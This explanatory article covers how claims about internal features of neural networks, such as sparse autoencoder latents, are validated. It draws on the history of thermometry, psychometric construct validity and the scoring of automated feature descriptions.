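# How claims about the internal features of neural networks are validated

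## What an internal feature is and why it cannot simply be observed

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how the steps inside a trained network produce its output. Researchers in this field often report that a network contains features, which are internal patterns that stand for things such as the Golden Gate Bridge, deception, or text in French. Validation means finding out whether such a report is true. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes validation as the last of three steps, after breaking the network into parts and describing what each part does.

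### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token. Each number is called an activation, the unit that outputs it is a neuron, and the whole list is an activation vector. Anyone with the model's files can run text through the model and save every activation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that biologists have no comparable access to a living brain.

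Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a 512-neuron layer of a small language model and reported one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Researchers therefore also look at directions. A direction is a weighted combination of many activations. To compute its value, researchers multiply each activation by its weight and add the results. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that properties of the text correspond to directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings. Known exceptions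 include days of the week and months of the year, which can lie on a circle and so take two dimensions to describe.

One proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features share one number. If the features are French text and program code, each worth 1 when present and 0 when absent, the network can store only French minus code. A stored value of 1 then means French, −1 means code and 0 means neither. The scheme fails only when a text contains both, because the two cancel and the stored value is again 0. If each feature appears independently in one text out of a hundred, both appear together in one out of ten thousand, so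 sharing causes few errors when features are rare, or "sparse" in the field's vocabulary. Researchers dispute whether superposition is what makes neurons polysemantic in large models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, reading neurons one at a time will not separate them. The most widely used tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

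z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the activation vector. The encoder multiplies it by a table of learned weights E and adds learned offsets b. The function σ, in its simplest form, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result, z, is a list much longer than h and mostly made of zeros. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector: each column of D is a direction, each entry of z is the amount of that direction to add, and c is a constant offset. An entry of z together with its column is a latent. Training adjusts E, b, D and c over a huge number of recorded activation vectors to make the following quantity small:

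loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of all the latent values times λ, a number the researcher chooses. The penalty pushes the SAE to use few latents at a time.

Take a toy layer with three neurons and an SAE with six latents, and leave out the offset c. On one token of a French recipe the activations are (6, 11, 4). Suppose the encoder returns 10 for the first latent, 5 for the second and zero for the other four, and suppose the first two directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The decoder computes

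10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8, 0) + (0, 3, 4) = (6, 11, 4)

The reconstruction is exact, so with λ = 1 the loss is just the penalty, 15. The second neuron's value of 11 is the sum of 8 from one latent and 3 from the other, which shows how a neuron can be hard to interpret even when the latents behind it are easy to interpret. With the first latent alone, the best reconstruction sets that latent to 12.4, leaving a squared error of 19.24 and a total loss of 31.64. Training therefore favours two latents here. A large enough λ would reverse that preference, so the researcher's choice of λ affects how many latents appear.

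The toy directions have length 1 because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents. It could halve both latent values and double both directions, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged but reduce the penalty from 15 to 7.5. Training usually prevents this by fixing every column of D at length 1.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors and rewrote 512 neurons as between 512 and 131,072 latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 3 models. Their dictionaries hold between about 16,000 and 1 million latents, and the training targets are between 10 and 150 active at once. These newer SAEs give each latent its own threshold for switching on, and they penalize the number of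 active latents instead of the sum of their activations. None of these dictionary sizes is a count of what the network represents, because latents can duplicate one another and some never switch on. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for the model Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million ever switch on.

### What the recording leaves open

The activations, directions and latent values in the toy calculation are recorded exactly, but researchers have to infer what each latent represents, such as "French" or "recipe", and how the network uses it. Both inferences could be wrong even if all the recorded values are correct. Researchers infer that the first latent stands for French by looking at which texts make it large. To conclude that the network relies on this latent when it writes French, they must also infer what happens in later layers.

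*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows from philosophy the distinction between the vehicle of a representation, here a neuron or a direction, and its content, the thing in the world that it represents. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes in the same paper. The vehicle can be measured directly, but the content is much harder to establish, because a pattern that appears with French text also appears with accented letters, French place names and, to a lesser degree, other Romance languages.

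Carefully chosen data can help narrow down what a latent responds to. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for latents tied to single languages in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and in two larger models. They used the same sentences translated into ten languages. For each language, they ranked the latents by their average value on that language minus their average on the other nine. Because the sentences have the same meaning in every language, a latent cannot score well for French merely by responding to topics that French people write about. For most languages, the top latent scored much higher than the rest.

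Even so, the label needed two qualifications. The value of the French latent on a French noun fell when the noun came at the end of a Spanish sentence, so the latent tracks the surrounding language as well as the word itself. "French" is still a reasonable short name for the top latent. But in six of the model's layers, the second-ranked latent for French was also one of the top two for Spanish, so something like "French or Spanish" would be more accurate for that one. A researcher who tested only French and English would not have noticed the overlap with Spanish.

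The list of latents is itself an inference, because an SAE is a model of the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that an SAE's latents are not the only way to divide up those activations. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A genuine unit of the network's computation may also have no name in any human language, and Barez and colleagues' definition of a concept allows for this.

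### Four things called a feature

*Position*, a paper on causality and interpretability claims (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), lists four different objects that researchers call features, all of them internal parts of the model that a researcher can alter. One has to know which object a claim is about before asking whether the claim is true.

The oldest usage of "feature" refers to a single neuron. The Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes, contain neurons that detect French text. According to Shi and colleagues, switching off one of these neurons raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in a model about a hundred times larger. So a neuron may plainly detect French yet have little effect on the model's predictions.

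A feature can also be a direction that a researcher constructs. To construct one for French, the researcher usually averages the activation vectors over many French texts, does the same for texts in another language, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result depends on the other language, so subtracting the Japanese average will generally give a different direction from subtracting the Spanish one.

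Today, "feature" most often means an SAE latent. The SAE produces a list of latents without being told to look for a particular concept, such as French, and the researcher then searches the list for one that fits. McDougall and colleagues use the word "latent" to distinguish the entries in this list from the features that the language model is supposed to contain. Deng and colleagues call the columns of D "features".

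Finally, a feature can be a node in a circuit. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that accounts for a particular behaviour, and its nodes may be neurons, larger components or latents. In one experiment, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) took as candidates all 425,984 latents from 26 SAEs, one for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, and only about 10,700 to 31,100 of them received a nonzero score on any one example. A French latent is a feature in this sense if it contributes to a stated task, such as choosing between "le" and "la", though it may have no part in the circuit for another task.

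Definitions of "feature" also differ in how much they require. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace (a direction or set of directions) and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. A direction that perfectly predicts whether text is French but has no causal effect would be a feature only under Joshi and colleagues' definition.

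### Six levels of claim

The verbs in claims about features are as ambiguous as the word "feature" itself. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. That result depends on how readers usually understand verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which is a matter of interpretation. Joshi and colleagues attribute it to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

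Shi and colleagues give a more precise scale, with six levels of claim about a feature. The levels are numbered roughly from weak to strong, but each claims something different, and a feature can meet one without meeting all those below it. For a supposed French-text feature, the levels are as follows.

1. *Encoded.* The activations carry some information about whether the text is French. It is enough that some procedure that reads the activations guesses better than one that does not, for instance one that always answers "not French". This is a low bar, and it is worth noticing that "encodes" is one of the verbs that Joshi and colleagues count as easily read in a much stronger sense.

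2. *Accessible.* A stated kind of decoder can read the property off to a stated accuracy. The measure is R², which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the property: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The kind of decoder matters a great deal. In the example where one number stores French minus code, and each occurs in one text out of a hundred, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately reaches an R² of 0.99. The best purely linear decoder reaches 0.5, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from activations, therefore does not show that French is absent.

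3. *Identified.* The direction found is the network's own direction for French, apart from its order in the list, its sign and its scale. Accurate reading does not establish this. Two latents that each blend French and Spanish could, in combination, reveal exactly how French a text is, and neither would be the French direction. For a trained network nobody has the true list to compare with, so a claim at this level leans on assumptions about how the activations arise.

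4. *Substitutable.* Researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the network carry on, and find that it handles French text about as well as before. The test concerns the whole dictionary at once, so it says little about any single latent. It can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Some SAEs learn to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Shi and colleagues report that this approach did less damage to the model's predictions, but that SAEs trained on output alone sent the computation along different routes from the original.

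5. *Causally used.* Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour, and does so by the route the claim describes. Deng and colleagues removed the directions of the top two French latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. Its loss rose much more on French than on Spanish or Japanese, although Spanish also suffered in some layers, which the shared latent explains. *LangFIR* (2026) reports similarly selective damage in Llama 3.1 8B, using a different way of choosing the latents. Removing a direction is a blunter operation than it sounds. In the toy layer, taking the French direction out of (6, 11, 4) subtracts 12.4 units of it, although the French latent stood at only 10. The extra 2.4 belongs to the recipe latent, whose direction overlaps. A rise in loss shows that something along the direction matters; that it works by the claimed route needs further evidence.

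6. *Mechanistically faithful.* The explanation correctly predicts the results of interventions that played no part in building it, inside the network as well as in its output. Suppose the account is that a French latent in an early layer switches on later latents for grammatical gender, and that these select "le" or "la". It then implies that forcing the French latent on in the middle of an English sentence will activate the same gender latents, and that holding those down will remove the preference between the two articles while leaving the rest of the French intact. Researchers can write both predictions down before running the model. If the output turns French but the gender latents stay silent, the feature may still be causally used, but this account of how it works is wrong.

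## How other sciences came to measure what they could not see

Physicists can see and measure a column of mercury, but they have to infer temperature from it. Similarly, psychologists can record a student's answers to a questionnaire, but they have to infer how anxious the student is. Interpretability researchers make the same kind of inference when they go from an activation to a feature. Both older fields worked on this problem for a long time, and physicists eventually solved it. Psychologists have had less success, but their problem is closer to interpreting an SAE's latents because they study many overlapping qualities instead of one.

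### Three thermometers that disagree

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, reconstructed the history of the thermometer in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To make a thermometer, one can mark the liquid's level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divide the distance between the marks into a hundred equal parts. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce Chang's comparison of three such thermometers. Each row gives their readings in the same surroundings.

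| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all agree at 0 and 100 because their makers calibrated them there. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. At most one of these can be the true temperature, and taking more readings doesn't help determine which, if any, is correct.

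Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). Scientists want to know a quantity X, here temperature, but can observe only another quantity Y, here the height of the liquid. To infer X from Y, they need a law, X = f(Y). To find f by experiment, they would have to compare values of Y with values of X. But their only values of X come from thermometers, which give a temperature only once somebody has assumed an f. Dividing the tube into equal parts amounts to assuming that f is a straight line, which can be true of at most one of the three liquids.

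Even the two fixed points on the thermometer scale took work to establish. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo) describes a committee that the Royal Society appointed in 1776, when the best thermometers gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, suspected that dissolved air was partly responsible. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive the air out, and the water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. The steam from boiling water, at a stated air pressure, proved a steadier reference than the water itself.

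### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc also looked for a way to find f without trusting any thermometer in advance. If one mixes equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, De Luc reasoned, the mixture must be exactly halfway between them. More generally, m₁ parts of water at temperature t₁ and m₂ parts at t₂ should give a mixture at

t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

An experimenter can therefore calculate the temperature of a mixture and compare it with the reading on each thermometer. De Luc's scale had 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, so a mixture calculated to be halfway between them should read 40. In the results De Luc published in 1772, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water only 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc declared it the natural choice.

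The formula holds only if warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature or, in modern terms, if the specific heat of water is constant. Two critics denied this. The chemist John Dalton argued that the true temperatures of the mixtures were higher than De Luc had calculated, while the mineralogist René-Just Haüy argued that they were lower. Measuring the specific heat of water at different temperatures would settle the matter, but that requires a thermometer that reads correctly over the whole range, which is what De Luc was trying to find.

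Pierre-Simon Laplace tried in 1821 to get the answer from theory. Many physicists of the time thought of heat as a fluid, caloric. Laplace supposed that each molecule of a gas holds an amount c of free caloric, which makes the molecules repel one another. From this, Laplace derived one equation for the pressure P of a gas of density ρ, and another for its temperature T:

P = K₁ρ²c²

T = K₂ρc²

Here K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing the first equation by the second gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. Density is inversely proportional to volume, so a gas at constant pressure must expand in exact proportion to its temperature, and a gas thermometer must give the true reading. Modern theory gives much the same result for an idealised gas, so Laplace's answer was nearly right, although his argument depended on a fluid that does not exist.

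### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, leaving aside which thermometer was true. He called this agreement comparability. Mercury thermometers lacked it at high temperatures, because the glass expands as well as the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. The table gives some of Regnault's readings in degrees Celsius, with an air thermometer for reference.

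| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two mercury readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Regnault compared air thermometers that held air at different densities. At 0°C, the air pressure was about 763 millimetres of mercury in one and about 583 in another. Their readings never differed by more than 0.29°C, even near 340°C.

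The test needs almost no theory of heat. It relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same oven read 360.5 and 354, at least one is wrong. De Luc's test, by contrast, assumed that specific heat is constant and that no heat disappears in mixing. If such a test fails, either the thermometer or one of the assumptions may be at fault. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out this difficulty for experiments in general. Chang calls Regnault's strategy minimalist overdetermination. The experimenter determines the same quantity more than once, with as few assumptions as possible, and checks whether the results match.

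Failing Regnault's test counts heavily against an instrument, but passing it proves much less, because all air thermometers could agree with one another and still be wrong in the same way. When Regnault compared air with another gas, the readings differed by almost 3°C near 320°C. If several types of thermometer had each passed but disagreed with one another, the test could not have chosen between them, and if no type had passed, physicists would have had no thermometer to use.

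### Progress by repeated correction

Some of the air in Regnault's air thermometer sat in thin tubes outside the heated part, and Regnault measured the temperature there with mercury thermometers, even though he had just shown that they were unreliable. Chang defends this because the tubes held little air, so an error there would hardly affect the result, and because they stayed at temperatures where mercury and air thermometers agree well. Above all, the final readings still had to pass the comparability test, however Regnault had obtained them.

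Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People first judged heat by touch. They took early instruments seriously because the readings agreed well enough with touch. The instruments then proved more consistent than touch, so people began to explain away their sensations when the two disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, what temperature is and what counts as measuring it cannot be settled independently, and scientists refined their answers to both together. The process is circular, but the theory and the instruments fit together better after each round.

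When the usual instrument fails, scientists can compare the results of different methods, as they did for the freezing point of mercury. Henry Cavendish had to assume, without proof, that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later measured the freezing point with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which produces a voltage that depends on temperature. Granados Mateo reports that these all gave about −40°C. For high temperatures, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. NYU quotes Chang's judgment that each of the critics' methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

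Such agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different sources of error. Temperatures measured from a voltage and from a volume of air are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so Pouillet's result is hard to put down to coincidence. Two mercury thermometers made with the same kind of glass would also have agreed, but that would have added almost no evidence, because they would tend to share the same errors.

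### Defining a quantity by its procedure

One response to all this is to deny that there is any hidden quantity to get right. Percy Bridgman, a physicist at Harvard, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures. This led him to ask what "pressure" could mean where nobody could measure it. In a 1927 book, he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view called operationalism. On this view, length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are strictly two concepts. Scientists may use one word for both only as a convenience, and only as long as the two procedures give the same numbers where both apply.

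Many psychologists liked the idea because they hoped it would make claims about the mind as open to public checking as measurements of length. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since an animal's last feeding, which anyone with a clock can check.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that if a procedure defines a concept, it cannot fail to measure that concept, so it makes no sense to ask whether the measurement is valid. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that science would end up with endless separate concepts of length and temperature, when one of its aims is to explain many observations with few concepts. Defining a concept by a procedure can also leave out part of what people mean by it. If hunger is defined as hours without food, two rats that have gone twelve hours without food are equally hungry, even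 if one has spent those hours running in a wheel and most people would expect it to be hungrier.

An interpretability researcher could do the same and define "the French feature" as whatever a particular latent measures. The claim could then not be refuted, but it would no longer be about French. Bridgman later conceded that his original formula, taken out of context, went too far, but operationalism did give psychologists the useful habit of stating exactly how they obtained a number.

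### A network of predictions

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the alternative that most of their field adopted, at least in name. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), they define a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists assume people have and reveal in their test results. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct. Since nobody can compare the scores with the construct directly, Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking them against everything the theory of the construct predicts.

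In their main example, a psychologist believes that a certain test measures proneness to anxiety. The scores have a correlation of .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Anxiety and academic ambition would explain this result equally well, so Cronbach and Meehl imagine further findings. The scores correlate .45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a person's thinking, and .68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher on average than depressed patients, who score higher than healthy people. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, whereas a measure of ambition probably would. No single result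 settles the matter, but of the two explanations, only anxiety fits all the results.

Cronbach and Meehl call the theory behind such predictions a nomological network, or network of laws. These laws can connect constructs to each other, constructs to observable things, or observable things to each other. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so a new construct with few connections is vague. At least some of the laws must involve observations, or the theory can't be tested.

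When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl let the researcher choose which to repair but require new data afterwards, because almost anyone can adjust a theory to fit existing results. They also point out that people who mean different things by a word cannot validate a test together. If one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test does not measure aggression and the second that it does. The same problem can arise with "deception" in language models, since some researchers will count misleading but true statements and others will not.

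The 1955 paper also has a version of Chang's story, with the same example. People first checked thermometers against touch, and later trusted thermometers over touch. Cronbach and Meehl say that the same happened with intelligence tests. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgements, but by 1955 they believed the test even if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid. The parallel is limited, because trust in thermometers was justified by their making melting points and gas pressures more regular. Trust in a psychological test needs a similar justification, not just familiarity with the test.

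Cronbach and Meehl wanted to estimate how valid a test is, and they showed how to set rough limits. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least .40² = 16% of the variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity, so at most 84% can reflect it. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that demands creativity, a tentative lower limit is .60² = 36%. This range is wide, but it is more informative than simply calling the test valid.

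### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A network of laws is hard to build, and Cronbach and Meehl gave no routine for checking one. Campbell and Fiske (1959) came closer to providing a routine in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They start by observing that every score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. In one early study, for instance, raters' scores for teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated .63. Raters who liked a teacher probably gave high marks for everything, since the two traits are unlikely to be so closely related.

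Campbell and Fiske distinguish three properties. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by very similar methods. Convergent validity is agreement between measures of the same trait by very different methods. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits correlate only weakly. To check all three at once, researchers measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table.

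The table below is part of the invented example in the 1959 paper. Its labels follow Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, which replaces the abstract traits with school pupils' self-esteem and self-disclosure (how readily they talk about themselves). The two methods are a questionnaire and a teacher's rating. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Self-esteem, questionnaire | Self-disclosure, questionnaire | Self-esteem, teacher | Self-disclosure, teacher |
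|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem, questionnaire | (.89) | | | |
| Self-disclosure, questionnaire | .51 | (.89) | | |
| Self-esteem, teacher | .57 | .22 | (.93) | |
| Self-disclosure, teacher | .22 | .57 | .68 | (.94) |

The reliabilities are high, so each measure gives consistent results. The two measures of self-esteem correlate .57, as do the two measures of self-disclosure, which is the evidence of convergence. Both figures are well above .22, the correlation between one trait measured by questionnaire and the other by teacher's rating, so the measures discriminate between the traits to some extent. Campbell and Fiske also ask that two measures of one trait agree better than measures of two traits by the same method. The questionnaire narrowly meets this criterion, with .57 against .51, but the teachers' ratings do not, because their ratings of the two traits correlate .68. Some of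 that .68 seems to come from the teachers' general impression of each pupil. Their last criterion, which needs at least three traits, is that the traits should show the same pattern of correlations whatever the method.

Real data often look much worse. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test for both. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated at only .13. A researcher who had only the ratings, with their reliabilities of about .8, could easily have thought they measured the two traits well.

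In a more recent example, raters agree fairly well with one another but fail to distinguish two supposedly separate symptoms of attention deficit disorder. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, discusses ratings by mothers, fathers and teachers of whether a child listens and whether the child is organised. Mothers and fathers agree fairly well on listening (.56) and on organisation (.44). But the mothers' ratings of listening predict the teachers' ratings of organisation slightly better (.38) than the mothers' ratings of organisation do (.35). After allowing for the raters' errors, Schimmack puts the correlation between the two symptoms at .99. The raters seem to be measuring something real, but a single symptom rather than two.

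The 1959 paper describes a test of "social intelligence" that failed in a similar way. Its parts correlated between .23 and .31 with one another, and between .29 and .40 with parts of an ordinary intelligence test that used different kinds of question, so there was no evidence of a separate social ability.

Psychologists cite these papers far more often than they follow them. The full matrix requires measuring every trait by every method, which takes a lot of work, and Trochim notes that reading it takes judgement, so two researchers may reach different conclusions from the same table. Schimmack argues that nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are, and that in the few cases with good evidence, only about 30% to 50% of the variation in rating scales reflects the intended trait. Researchers have recently applied these methods to AI. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*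 (2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 56 tests of AI models, checking whether tests of the same supposed ability rank the models more similarly than tests of different abilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for applying Cronbach and Meehl's approach to tests of language models. Both papers deal with what models can do rather than what happens inside them, which is what a claim about a feature describes.

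### What this asks of a claim about a feature

The first test is reliability, as it was for Regnault. A measurement should survive changes that ought to make no difference. A French latent, for example, should also activate on a new sample of French texts, and it should reappear in a second SAE that differs only in the random numbers at the start of its training. A latent that disappears under such changes fails this test, as the mercury thermometers did at 350°C.

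Convergence requires methods with different weaknesses. Suppose a French latent and a direction computed by subtracting averages both give high values on the same texts. If researchers derived both from the same French and English texts, both may be responding to accented letters, and their agreement would be closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. The evidence for validity would be stronger if the latent also gave high values on French text without accents, and if switching it off made the network worse at French.

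Discrimination is probably the easiest requirement to forget, and Deng and colleagues' second-ranked French latent failed it in several layers. A small matrix would make the check routine. French and Spanish would replace the traits, and a latent and a probe would replace the questionnaire and the teacher.

Finally, researchers have to be ready to correct the instrument, which may mean changing the SAE, the label or the theory, and then to test the new version on new data. They usually start from a person's judgement that certain texts are French or deceptive, just as the measurement of temperature started from touch. That judgement is good enough to begin with, and a better measure may one day correct it. Researchers lack even this starting point for a unit of computation that matches no human concept.

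In some ways researchers who study neural networks have a far easier task than Regnault or Campbell and Fiske had. Anyone with a model's files can copy it exactly, so two laboratories can study the same network. A student who retakes a test may remember the questions, but a network with fixed weights keeps no trace of earlier runs. Under the same settings it produces the same activations each time, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Exact repetition is therefore easy, but a thousand identical runs provide no more information than one. Researchers learn something from repetition only when they vary the texts, the SAE or the method.

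Interpretability researchers' greatest advantage is that they can alter the network at will. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores, a view that fits realism about unseen things. Psychologists can rarely make people more anxious without changing much else about them, but an interpretability researcher can force a latent associated with French up or down and see what the network writes. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) points out that such interventions can settle questions that observation alone cannot, and that a trial that would require an animal in research on living brains requires only one run of the network. The same paper notes that networks trained alike can carry out a task by different algorithms. Laboratories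 that all study copies of one model may therefore agree completely about a feature that the next model does not have.

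## Testing a description against what activates the feature

Most labels on features start from examples. Researchers run a large collection of text through the network, record how strongly a neuron or latent activates on each token, and collect the passages where it activates most. A person or a second language model reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "mentions of coffee". Another person or model sees only the description and predicts where the feature will activate in new text. The closer the predictions are to the actual activations, the better the description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes this as the standard procedure for both neurons and SAE latents. The procedure tests only what activates a feature, so even a perfect description would not show what the network does with that feature.

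### Turning predictions into a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure and applied it to every neuron of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then simulated the neuron by predicting its activation on every token of some test passages from the description alone. In a later version, described in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), GPT-4 typically writes the description from five of the 20 text fragments with the highest activations. GPT-3.5 then predicts the activations in five other high-activation fragments and five random ones.

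The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activations:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the recorded activation on a token, p is the predicted one, ā and p̄ are their averages, and Σ is the sum over all test tokens. Suppose a feature's activations on "We drank coffee and left" are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0. A simulator given the description "mentions of coffee" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both averages are 2, and the score is 60 / √(48 × 80) = 0.97. If the description had been "verbs for drinking" and the simulator had predicted 10 for "drank" and 0 for the other words, the score would have been −0.32.

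In its summary, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the neuron descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, under 1%, had a description that scored at least 0.8.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) added two simpler tests. In detection, a language model judge reads the description and a passage, then predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the judge decides whether those tokens fit the description. Both tests are commonly scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active passages that the judge accepts and the share of inactive ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5. SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, instead uses the share of correct answers, according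 to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

### Testing a label on the examples that suggested it

If researchers checked "mentions of coffee" against the passages that suggested it instead of new text, the description would fit because its author chose it to fit. It would fit just as well if the passages had coffee in common only by chance. *Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence for SAE features, calls this check circular. Cronbach and Meehl asked for new data after any repair to a theory for the same reason. Some recent work still comes close to this circular check. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads a latent's top passages and returns both a description and an interpretability score. Such a score can show that the passages have something in common, but not that the description would predict the latent's activations on new text.

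Testing a description on new text from the same source solves only part of the problem, because the description may not hold for text from other sources. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with dates, such as "On 16 June 2006", and those from novels described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher who had only the Quora data could have written the description "questions about songs", tested it on more Quora questions and seen it succeed.

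The neuron was not unusual among the 25 in the study, which showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. So the top sentences along most random directions in BERT look meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and because each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along an arbitrary direction are then likely to be close neighbours.

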